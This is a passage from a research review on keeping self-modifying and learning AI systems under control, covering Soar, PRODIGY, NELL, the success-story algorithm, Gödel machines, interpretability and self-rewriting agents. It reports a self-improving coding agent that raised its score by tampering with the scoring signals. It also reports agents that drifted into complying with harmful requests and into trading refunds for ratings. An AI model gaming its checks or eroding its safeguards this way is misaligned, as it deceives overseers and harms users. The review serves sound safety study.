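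The restriction does not always reduce the total work. If each goal lies at the end of its own branch of a tree, there are no duplicate paths to avoid, and a full set of specific chunks takes as much work to match as one general chunk. But a general chunk can add all of that work at once when it is learned, whereas specific chunks add it gradually, which gives people a chance to notice the slowdown and respond.

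It also did not entirely prevent slowdown as chunks accumulated. In the Grid task, each action took about twice as long with 142 quick-to-match chunks as it had before learning, and nine times as long with only 17 of the original chunks.

### Keeping what the learning process threw away

Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, found another solution that did not change the language. They suspected that the learning process itself was producing rules that took too much computation to run, so they split the process into stages and measured how much computation the unfinished rule needed after each stage.

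In their example, Soar must get from A to C on a small grid. A is next to B and D, so Soar has two possible moves. A preference for going right takes it to B, which is next to A, C and E. From these three moves it again chooses the one to the right and reaches C, after considering five moves in all.

The trace that produces the learned rule leaves out preferences like "go right", because designers thought they affected only how quickly Soar found an answer. Without the preference, the rule matches the three neighbours of D as well as the three neighbours of B. That makes two partial matches for the first step and six for the second, a total of eight instead of five. The gap widens quickly with the length of the path, reaching 1,364 partial matches against 20 in the five-step example.

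Kim and Rosenbloom found two more losses of this kind. During problem solving, Soar can combine equivalent results and process them once. For instance, if routes through B and D both lead to E, Soar needs to continue from E only once, but the learned rule follows each route separately. The learned rule also loses the structure of the original solution, which had kept some parts of the matching separate.

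They changed the learning process to keep all three kinds of information, and proved that using a learned rule could then never take more computation than the problem solving it replaced. In a small test, the change removed the slowdowns in several tasks that had produced chunks requiring a lot of computation. The learned rules were somewhat more specialised than before, but less specialised than those learned in the restricted language.

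The worst case mattered because researchers increasingly used Soar for programs that had to act in real time without supervision. A program that is ten times faster on average can still slow down disastrously at a crucial moment. Without a guarantee against such slowdowns, the only safe choice for these programs was to turn learning off.

This guarantee covers each rule separately, so a program could still become slow if it had too many rules, even if each was quick to match. Kim and Rosenbloom credit Robert Doorenbos with largely solving that problem in 1993 and 1994. His methods shared the work of checking conditions that many rules had in common and avoided work on rules that could not apply. They let a system learn more than a million rules, with matching time growing more slowly than the number of rules. Faster matching does not help a person foresee what the rules will do together,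 however, and XCON's maintainers were struggling with 6,200.

### PRODIGY and the utility problem

Other learning programs had the same trouble as Soar, and researchers called it the utility problem. The best-known study of it used PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for controlling its own search. Zito-Wolf's 1991 review, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, covers Steven Minton's 1988 book on how PRODIGY learned.

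When PRODIGY makes an instructive choice, such as one that leads to a dead end, it proves why the choice turned out as it did. It then turns the relevant parts of the proof into a general rule, such as one that rejects that choice whenever the same conditions hold. If PRODIGY's description of the problem is complete and correct, the rule is correct too.

Minton pointed out that a correct rule can still slow PRODIGY down, because the system has to check the rule's conditions whenever it might apply but saves time only when it does. Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies at one decision in 20, it saves an average of 5 milliseconds per decision, for a net gain of 3. If it applies at one decision in 100, it saves an average of 1 millisecond, for a net loss of 1. So the same rule can speed PRODIGY up on one set of problems and slow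 it down on another, and nobody could tell which from the rule alone.

PRODIGY therefore simplified each new rule to make it faster to check, tracked how much time the rule took to check and how much it saved, and discarded it if checking took more time than it saved. It usually kept only about a fifth of the rules it generated. Minton tested the remaining rules on several hundred problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. They made PRODIGY two to three times faster, close to what rules written by people achieved. Minton found that both simplifying and discarding rules were critical, even though the discarded rules were logically sound.

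PRODIGY learned rules only during a training phase. A second phase measured how useful the rules were, and the tests came after that. The speedup was therefore achieved with a rule set that had stopped growing, which is easier to predict than one that keeps changing, as Soar's does.

Zito-Wolf also noted weaknesses in the filter. When several rules overlapped, it could credit useless ones with part of the savings from good ones, which made the good ones look worse than they were. The results also depended on which problems PRODIGY was trained on and in what order. Minton started with easy problems because PRODIGY learned its most useful rules from the simplest examples and tended to learn overly specific ones from complicated examples. To predict what PRODIGY would learn, someone would have needed to know its whole training schedule.

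*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) attributes PRODIGY's success or failure to the kind of explanation it finds. PRODIGY does well when its explanations are not recursive, meaning that they do not contain smaller versions of themselves. An explanation of how to reach the bottom block in a tower is recursive, because PRODIGY has to remove the block above it, and before that the one above that. A rule learned from a tower of three therefore does not cover a tower of four. An explanation of why PRODIGY cannot pick up a second block while its hand is full is not recursive, so it is the same for a tower of any height.

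Zito-Wolf reports that, in Etzioni's analysis, explanations of success tend to be recursive and explanations of failure do not. This probably explains why most of the useful rules in Minton's results came from failures or from goals that interfered with each other, and few came from successes.

Etzioni predicted from this theory that if PRODIGY was benefiting from non-recursive explanations, a program should be able to find them in the definition of the problem, without solving any examples. He wrote such a program, called STATIC, and it matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's problem areas. This result is attractive for anyone who wants a predictable system, because STATIC can produce its rules in advance. People could test all the rules before the program did anything, and the rules would not depend on the order of the training problems. However, the theory predicts that STATIC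 can match PRODIGY only in some cases, and all the test problems came from simple artificial worlds.

### Fast rules that are wrong

An expensive chunk gives the right answer too slowly. Soar can also learn an overgeneral chunk, which fires in situations where it gives the wrong answer. The two faults need different remedies, because limiting the computation needed to match a rule doesn't prevent the rule from being wrong.

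Soar's overgeneral chunks come from conditions that the trace leaves out, not from rewards as in classifier systems. Suppose Soar controls the heating program's room. One rule proposes turning the heater on whenever the room is cold and the heater is off, and a preference allows this choice only when the window is shut. With the window shut, Soar works through a subgoal, chooses the heater and issues the command. It then traces the command back to the facts behind it, but the trace skips the preference, which is the only place the window is mentioned. The resulting chunk turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and the heater is off, even if the window is open.

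Kim and Rosenbloom explain that designers thought it safe to skip preferences because a preference only guides the search, while a separate test decides whether Soar has reached its goal. Skipping them is dangerous when the programmer uses a preference to decide what is right and not just what to try first. If the subgoal had ended with a rule that worked out whether the room would warm up, the trace would have passed through that rule and picked up the window condition. Kim and Rosenbloom's own change, made to reduce computation, would probably also have kept that condition in the chunk.

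A chunk can also miss a condition because the original reasoning depended on not finding something. Suppose Soar uses a subgoal to look at every window and mark the open ones. It finds none, so it turns on the heater. The decision depended on there being no marks, but the marks would have existed only inside the subgoal. The chunk has no fact from before the subgoal to check instead, so it may turn on the heater when a window is open.

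Recent versions of Soar have a setting for each of these problems. One adds the relevant preferences to a chunk's conditions. The other stops Soar from forming a permanent rule from reasoning that relied on something being absent from the subgoal. Both make learning safer by making it narrower or less frequent, much as the restricted language did to limit the time spent matching rules. The programmer must still judge which preferences and absences matter, and chunking still provides no way to remove a bad chunk once Soar has learned it.

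Chunking can change a system's behaviour even when every chunk is correct. Rosenbloom and colleagues gave Soar a procedure for subtracting multi-digit numbers one column at a time, through a series of subgoals. Chunking replaced the subgoals with rules that produced their results directly. Because Soar fires all matching rules together, it began to write the answers and borrowing marks for all the columns at once. The digits were right, but Soar no longer followed the step-by-step procedure. The researchers called this "not very realistic motor behavior" and switched chunking off for any goal that involved acting on the outside world.

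## Whether people and built-in tests could correct what was learned

When the Soar researchers switched off chunking for actions in the outside world, they limited what learning could affect without changing the form of the rules. Lenat had done something similar when he prevented EURISKO from changing its scoring code, and so did the team that restricted Soar's rule language. These steps suggest a third view, separate from the cases for and against explicit rules. On this view, control depends mainly on what a learner may change and on who or what approves the changes, whether it stores knowledge as rules or weights.

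The best argument for this view is that gaming in classifier systems and evolved programs depended more on the scoring than on the form of the knowledge. Designers who want control should therefore work on the scoring first. A limit on what a learner may change also applies to rules that nobody has had time to read.

Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, developed methods that fit this view. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a test for a learner's changes to itself that works with a wide variety of learning methods, including neural networks. Bas Steunebrink, a later member of the group, thought people might have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, test it occasionally as schools test children, and correct it when necessary (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Bas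 Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) wanted systems whose overall properties follow from the properties of their parts. They argued that such a system needs a way to determine whether a change can preserve a desired property.

Notation could still matter on this view, because the person or program that approves a change has to be able to judge it. In the methods below, the judge ranges from a teacher who never sees the rules to a program that requires a proof.

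### Correction by instruction

In *An Instructable Production System*, Rychener and Newell (1977) planned to build a generally intelligent system by instructing it. It would start with a small set of production rules, called the Kernel, and grow to several thousand rules. Every part of the system was open to instruction, including how it understood language.

The instructor could watch the system work, interrupt it and ask it questions in simplified English, but could not look at the rules. Rychener and Newell banned this to find out whether production rules are independent enough for people to add them one at a time. A programmer who can see the rules might make them work together through hidden arrangements, the "implicit context" that Davis and King described, and the test would then prove little. The ban also let several instructors share the system without learning each other's programming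 habits. TEIRESIAS, by contrast, showed the expert the rule at fault.

The first lessons took place in a simulated workshop with machines, stacks of materials, and ways of moving things around. Once the system knew the basics, the instructors planned to spoil some materials, introduce machine errors, or change orders at the last minute, and to judge the approach by how well the system handled these problems.

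In a sample session, the instructor explained how to examine an object. The system should look at the location and test whether anything is there. If so, it should find the top item and view it, and otherwise it should report failure. The Kernel turned this explanation into four rules that closely followed the instructor's words. The instructor then told it to examine the object at location L23, but it soon stopped because nobody had taught it how to test a status. One more rule taught it the test, and it then needed a lesson on finding the top item. An instructor who had lost track could type "What want?" to see the system's most recent unmet goal.

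This works well for missing knowledge, because the system stops at a goal it can identify. Wrong knowledge is harder to correct this way, because a system with a bad rule keeps running and the instructor sees only its behaviour, which may have several causes.

According to Rychener and Newell, to learn, such a system would have to detect errors, construct possible new methods, replace the right old methods with them, test and debug them, and have somewhere safe to experiment. They organised its knowledge by means-ends analysis, which links each goal to methods for reaching it. *Problems in Building an Instructable Production System* (Rychener et al., 1977) made this the basis of instruction as well as problem solving. This structure made new methods easy to attach to a goal and possibly helped with replacing old ones, but they acknowledged that it didn't help with most of the other tasks.

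By May 1977 the Kernel had about 150 rules, and the system could do only simple things in the workshop. The team had already tried "a good dozen kernels". The general plan had held up fairly well, but the details were hard to get right. They felt the system needed a substantial set of abilities before teaching could begin. But they expected that if they designed those abilities themselves, in the usual way, people could instruct the resulting system in only a few directions. A much leaner Kernel would be easier to teach in principle, but it had to be unlike any program they were used to designing.

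They concluded that they would have to keep going back to the most basic level and trying again. When instruction failed, people who could see the system's rules fixed it by ordinary programming.

### Review by people in NELL

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was a much later Carnegie Mellon program. It was meant to read the web every day, for ever, and to get better at reading as it went. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report on a run of 67 days. They gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components proposed new facts:

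- One learned text patterns, such as "mayor of X", and looked for phrases that fitted them.
- Another found lists and tables on web pages that contained known examples, and took the other entries.
- A statistical classifier used numerical weights to judge the form of a phrase. A last word of "peak", for example, counted in favour of a mountain.
- A rule learner looked for regularities among accepted facts and wrote them as readable rules.

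A fixed program then decided which facts to accept. It accepted a fact if one component gave the fact a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The text-pattern component set its probability at 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of patterns that had found the fact. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so a fact needed four patterns or support from another component. The program also rejected facts that contradicted earlier ones, such as a claim that a known city was an athlete. It never withdrew a fact it had accepted.

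Human judges checked 100 randomly chosen facts from each third of the run.

| Iterations (about one a day) | Facts accepted | Correct in the sample | Implied number of wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

With samples of this size, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points, but the fall is much larger. NELL accepted 242,453 facts in total, of which about 74% were correct. About half of the incorrect facts came from the last third of the run.

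Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline: NELL found the easiest facts first, and its mistakes led to more mistakes. They did not measure how much each contributed, but they traced an example of the second. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies" as a baked good. Many web pages also discuss the cookies that browsers store, so the text-pattern component learned that "X are enabled in" indicates a baked good and used this pattern to find "persistent cookies". The classifier had learned that the names of baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also classified the phrase as a baked good. Because the two components agreed, NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good, and the components could then use this false fact as a training example.

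NELL's design relied on its components making different mistakes. If two components are each wrong about one phrase in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one phrase in a hundred. In the cookies case, their mistakes were related because both components had learned from the same true fact.

The damage was also very uneven. The judges checked up to 25 facts from each period for 14 of the categories and relations. All but one of the sampled scientists were correct, but accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while the number of accepted "games" rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Spam from online casinos had filled the category with phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Someone who checked only the scientists would have seen little sign of a problem.

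During the run, a person reviewed only the output of NELL's rule learner, which ran after every ten iterations and produced an average of 66.5 new rules each time. The reviewer approved a rule that an athlete in the NBA probably plays basketball, for example, but rejected one that, roughly, a media company that is a kind of blog is probably a newspaper in New York. The reviewer approved 92% of the rules and rejected about five per batch. Reviewing a batch took only a few minutes, much less than the 10 to 15 minutes a day that Carlson and colleagues had planned to allow for human help.

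This is good evidence that readable rules are quick to approve, since nobody could have judged 66 sets of numerical weights in that time. However, most of NELL's facts came from its other components, and it accepted only 1,914 facts, fewer than 1% of the total, on the rule learner's evidence alone. Carlson and colleagues also did not report how many of the approved rules were wrong.

The pattern "X are enabled in" was as easy to read as any of the rules, and a person could have rejected it in seconds if shown it. Carlson and colleagues proposed adding this kind of check to later versions. NELL would flag uncertain patterns, such as one that fits only a few members of a category, for a person to judge. A single judgment could prevent many wrong facts. The cookies case supports the third view quite strongly, because the mistake was readable but nobody was responsible for approving patterns.

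### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted a learner to correct itself without a reviewer. Their success-story algorithm lets the learner change itself first and then checks whether its rewards have come faster since. The learner has a single life that never restarts. Before it makes a change, it saves the old settings. At each check, it compares its average reward since the latest surviving group of changes with its average since the group before that, or since the start of its life if there was none. If the newer average is not higher, it restores the old settings, then tests the previous group in the same way. The changes that remain always satisfy

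R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …,

where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time, t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times at which the surviving groups of changes began.

Suppose the heating program earns a point for every warm hour. After 10 days it has 100 points, and Rule 3 writes Rule 5, which turns on the heater without checking the window. Someone often leaves the window open, so the program earns only 60 points in the next 10 days. Its average since Rule 5 is 6 points a day, below its lifetime average of 8, so the algorithm removes Rule 5 without any information about windows. But Rule 3 can write the same rule again, whereas EURISKO at least tried to write rules against repeating a mistake.

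The algorithm can also remove a good change. Suppose that on day 10 the program makes an improvement, after which it earns 14 points a day. By day 20 it has 240 points, and the algorithm keeps the change because 14 is more than the lifetime average of 12. Then severe weather cuts its earnings to 6 points a day for 20 days. By day 40 it has 360 points, an average of 9 a day over its life but only about 8.7 since the improvement, so the algorithm undoes the improvement, even if the room would have been colder still without it. Schmidhuber and colleagues accepted that their method makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does.

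The main test used a learner that had to find up to seven goals in a maze, with harder goals added over time. The learner searched for short programs that reached a goal, then made the instructions in those programs more likely in later searches. When it kept its knowledge from one set of goals to the next, the success-story algorithm reduced the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. When it started afresh with each set, the total fell from 1.67 million to 1.05 million. The algorithm kept only about 6% of the changes in the first case and 16% in the second.

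After finding the fifth goal, the learner favored the simplest program for reaching it too strongly, and the search for the sixth goal took a long time. The algorithm eventually undid some of what the learner had learned from the fifth goal, which made it easier to find a program for the sixth. Someone reviewing the learner's changes by hand would probably have approved the ones that were later undone, since they came from a program that worked.

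In another test, the learner could change the probabilities of its own instructions, including the instruction that made these changes. It trained on arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty. After about 100 million trials it could compute (x + y − z)⁸ almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The learner had changed itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of the changes remained. No person could have reviewed them all as they happened, but the final program is easy to read. It subtracts y from z, subtracts the result from x, and squares the answer three times.

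The learner in this design has some control over when its changes are checked, because one of its instructions ends a series of changes and can postpone the next check. Schmidhuber and colleagues included this instruction because some changes take time to show a benefit, but it also lets the learner delay the removal of a bad change. In the test with sums, they limited this by fixing the check at every fifth reward after a series of changes had ended. A change that stopped all rewards would still have delayed the check that should remove it. They gave every instruction a minimum probability, so the learner would eventually try something else.

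The success-story algorithm measures only the amount of reward, so it would keep any trick that increased reward. A program that deleted the answer files in the GenProg experiment would have passed every check. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) called the algorithm a simple and general method "waiting to be re-discovered", which suggests that few other researchers had adopted it.

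### Proving that a change will help

The success-story algorithm detects a bad change only after the learner has been running with it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would make a change only after proving it useful. The machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the task, while the other searches for a rewrite and a proof that it is worth making. A rewrite can replace any of the machine's software, including the program that searches for proofs. For these proofs, the designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever they know about the environment, and the penalties and rewards of different events. They also define success with a utility function, *u*, which is typically the expected total reward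 over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present software).

The present software would go on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrites it might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this rewrite, with its effects on all later ones, is better than waiting for another. The machine does not have to calculate either side exactly. For example, if a rewrite takes almost no time and doubles the speed of part of the proof search, it may be easy to prove that the left side is larger.

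A working Gödel machine would have avoided several of EURISKO's faults. EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code because the two often give the same result, whereas a Gödel machine would have needed a proof that each replacement was worth making. It also could not have adopted a new scoring method just because that method promised higher scores, since it may change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the present one. Lenat protected one part of EURISKO from the rest, while Schmidhuber protected none of the Gödel machine's software and relied on the proof requirement to rule out harmful changes.

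Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, the machine can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. Axioms can also be consistent but false. If the heating program had an axiom that a cold room always warms up when the heater is on, it could validly prove that checking the window wastes time, even though an open window would keep the room cold.

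The utility function also has to be right. A proof that every change increased production would not save the owner of Wiener's bottle factory from bankruptcy. Schmidhuber mentions an environment where the greatest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The deletion would be correct according to its utility function, and the proof condition includes no step at which a person could object.

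The machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber replied that people face the same limits. That is true when people rely on proofs, but they also adopt changes that have worked in tests, as does the success-story algorithm. A Gödel machine can use evidence about an uncertain world only if its axioms let it turn that evidence into a proof about expected reward.

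The search for proofs could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among possible proof methods according to their probabilities. If a method has probability *P* and would find a proof in *f* steps, the searcher needs at most about *f*/*P* steps. A method written as 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 equally likely ones, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the searcher could take 10²⁰ times as long as the method alone. Schmidhuber hoped the machine would soon find ways to speed up its search. He left open the practical question of which useful theorems people should supply at the start.

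His paper is entirely theoretical. Ten years later, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that building a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". Steunebrink had finished Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and that of other programs. A program gets about 50 million chances a second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. It can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the underlying system.

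Steunebrink pointed out that theorem provers usually assume that nothing changes while they work. A Gödel machine, however, has to prove things about running software, including the prover itself. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle. It implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. That could be a problem for a machine that has to approve a new version of itself that will also act on its own proofs.

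Steunebrink thought both ways of making a change were dangerous. If a program modifies itself directly, the change may be impossible to undo. If it builds a modified successor instead, people may be unable to stop a flawed but powerful one. He was working on both the Gödel machine and a system meant to grow under supervision, which he called hedging his bets.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who or what approves | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
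|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (Rychener and Newell) | A teacher who sees only behaviour | Gaps that stop the system | Wrong rules that have not yet caused visible trouble | Constant attention, and a dozen redesigns of the Kernel |
| Rule review (NELL) | A person, after every ten iterations | Rules that are obviously false | Mistakes in the parts that nobody reviews | A few minutes per batch |
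| Success-story algorithm | A comparison of reward rates | Changes followed by slower reward | Changes that earn the wrong reward | Time spent living with bad changes, and the loss of some good ones |
| Gödel machine | A proof | Any change without a proof that it helps | Errors in the axioms or the utility function | A complete formal description, and possibly an enormous search |

The methods also differ in when they act. NELL's reviewer and the Gödel machine's proof condition stop a bad change before it takes effect. The teacher and the success-story algorithm respond to results, which is acceptable if a mistake means a few cold days but not if the first mistake could do serious harm. Wiener worried about this second case, in which operators learn too late that they should have used the off switch. Soar's restricted language and EURISKO's protected code also worked in advance, without anyone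 having to judge individual rules, but they stopped only the kinds of fault their designers had thought of.

The third view explains NELL's decline better than notation does, and the success-story algorithm shows that a learner can correct some of its own mistakes without anyone reading them. Notation still matters, though. NELL's reviewer could check a batch of rules in a few minutes because they were in familiar terms, and could reject a false rule even if it would have increased the number of accepted facts. Automatic methods can do the same only if someone has already built that judgement into the reward or the axioms. For example, a learner that earned a point for every baked good it listed would have kept persistent cookies, although most people would see at once that they are not a baked good.

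## Compared with neural networks and with language-model agents that rewrite themselves

NELL's reviewer could reject a bad rule in seconds, which nobody could do with a list of weights. This is an advantage of rules, but we can't tell from it whether NELL as a whole was easier to control than a neural network doing the same job, because its designers had no such network to compare it with.

The accounts of the other systems in this history also lack a comparison with a network that learned the same task, whether that was configuring computers (XCON), designing fleets (EURISKO) or solving puzzles (Soar). These systems were also tiny by present standards. Even XCON had only thousands of rules, whereas Qwen3-32B, a language model of moderate size, has about 32 billion weights and has to handle text on almost any subject. If people find the network harder to understand, its broader subject matter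 could account for much of the difference.

Designers also supervised the symbolic systems unusually closely. Lenat, for example, deleted EURISKO's mistaken heuristics every morning. A neural network might have looked well behaved too if its designer had been able to delete its mistakes in the same way.

The experiments by Muggleton, Ai and their colleagues do not fill this gap, because they did not test whether people could understand a network. A fair test would involve training a set of rules and a network to the same accuracy on the same task, planting the same fault in both, and measuring how often people could predict the mistakes and correct them without causing new ones.

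NELL accidentally came close to such a test when its text patterns and its statistical classifier both labeled persistent cookies as a baked good. A person could have deleted the pattern "X are enabled in" without losing anything. Setting the classifier's weight for "cookies" to zero would also have lowered NELL's confidence that oatmeal cookies are a baked good. But deleting a written rule that anything ending in "cookies" is a baked good would have had the same drawback, so the difference came from what each component had learned, not from how it stored it.

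### How well people can read a neural network

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they work together. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier.

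The internal activity consists of activations, long lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a particular input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original numbers. The score is

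1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation),

so always guessing the mean would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. Lenat had similarly found the cause of H59's high score by watching the program's internals as it ran.

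The researchers can also use an edited description to change what the model does. When Claude was completing a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description showed that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings made little sense. By contrast, Lenat could remove a heuristic from EURISKO by deleting it, even if he could not foresee all the consequences.

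A bigger weakness is that the descriptions can be false. For example, they may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and check them by other methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version that started its training on entirely implausible statements. It could rebuild activations nearly as well as the normal versions, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The score rewards text that helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not the text is true. MYCIN's explanations left things out, but they reported rules the program had really used.

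Another approach splits activations into components called features and labels each one by the text that activates it most strongly. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found two features that both appeared to represent the colour green. When they suppressed one, Claude said that grass was red. Suppressing the other did not change that answer, but it did change Claude's answer to a question about the numerical code for green. Haase had found a similar difference between how AM's CANONIZE heuristic was described and what it did.

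Goel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could pick out the feature that mattered from three to five similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the text that activated each feature. Adding information about which later features each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and the best combination reached 0.355. The test covered only ten groups of features, but it suggests that people who rely on labels alone will often choose the wrong part to change.

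Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks a full explanation is closer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. Many functions that look unrelated developed from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

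Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs, though some probably do. If Cammarata is right, a network's individual neurons may be about as readable as XCON's individual rules were. People would still have to work out what billions of connections do together, and XCON's maintainers had trouble with thousands of rules.

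### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language-model agent combines a neural network with an ordinary program that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. People can read that program, and some agents can rewrite it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites itself. It is tested after each change, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before it changed itself. The system starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants.

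1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on the test and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents attempt another 140.
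5. The system adds the new agent to the archive unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

The researchers ran this loop 80 times for each benchmark. On SWE-bench, which tests how well agents change existing software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights of the underlying language models never changed, so all of the gain came from the readable code around them. One change let the agent view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

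Two comparison runs did worse. One always used the original agent to make the changes. The other kept only the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The archive helped because some useful changes lowered the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm might have undone such changes before they led to better agents.

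The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the tasks in the other benchmark, Polyglot, twice as many as the original agent. This is good evidence that it had not merely learned to exploit SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues did find gaming when they tried the system on a safety problem, the tendency of language models to make things up. One version raised its score without fixing the fault, by tampering with the signals that the scoring code used to detect it. A program in the GenProg experiments raised its score in a very similar way, by deleting the answer files. The system could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, but this did not prevent the gaming, because this version changed the information that went into its score.

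The archive made the cheating easier to trace. It holds every version, its ancestry and the exact edits between versions, so a reviewer can read just the changes instead of the whole program. A person can also check every change in a run of 80, which would be much harder with the 500,000 changes that Schmidhuber's learner made to itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated changes could make an agent's logic too complex to follow. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. They also suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that could halt the rest, similar to EURISKO's protected meta-level.

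Later designs leave less of the system fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, and has improved at several kinds of task. EURISKO could also edit that procedure, but its attempts always caused bugs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, so early changes count even if their benefits appear late. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a task. That leaves little time to check a tool before the agent uses it.

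### What agents learned from their own experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured whether agents became less safe as they improved. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies for later use. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes. Although the notes came from ordinary programming, the agent refused far fewer requests when it had them, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

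The same work includes agents that changed their weights and others that changed text or code, so it is the closest thing to a comparison of the two forms of self-modification.

| What changed | Form | Refusals or safe answers before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by training on tasks it had invented | Weights | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| The coding agent's notes | Text | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
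| The order of steps in a group of agents | Code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety declined in all three, even where the changes were readable. The fixes only partly worked. For the notes, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and for the weights they added some safety training. The models and tests differed too much for the table to show which form is easier to repair.

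The form did affect how easily the researchers could find a cause. When a model trained itself, its safety fell gradually over 200 steps, and the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful that they could have removed. A customer-service agent with a written memory behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then much worse by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Anyone who read the log could see where it went wrong. The agent was assigning credit, as Rule 3 did in the heating program.

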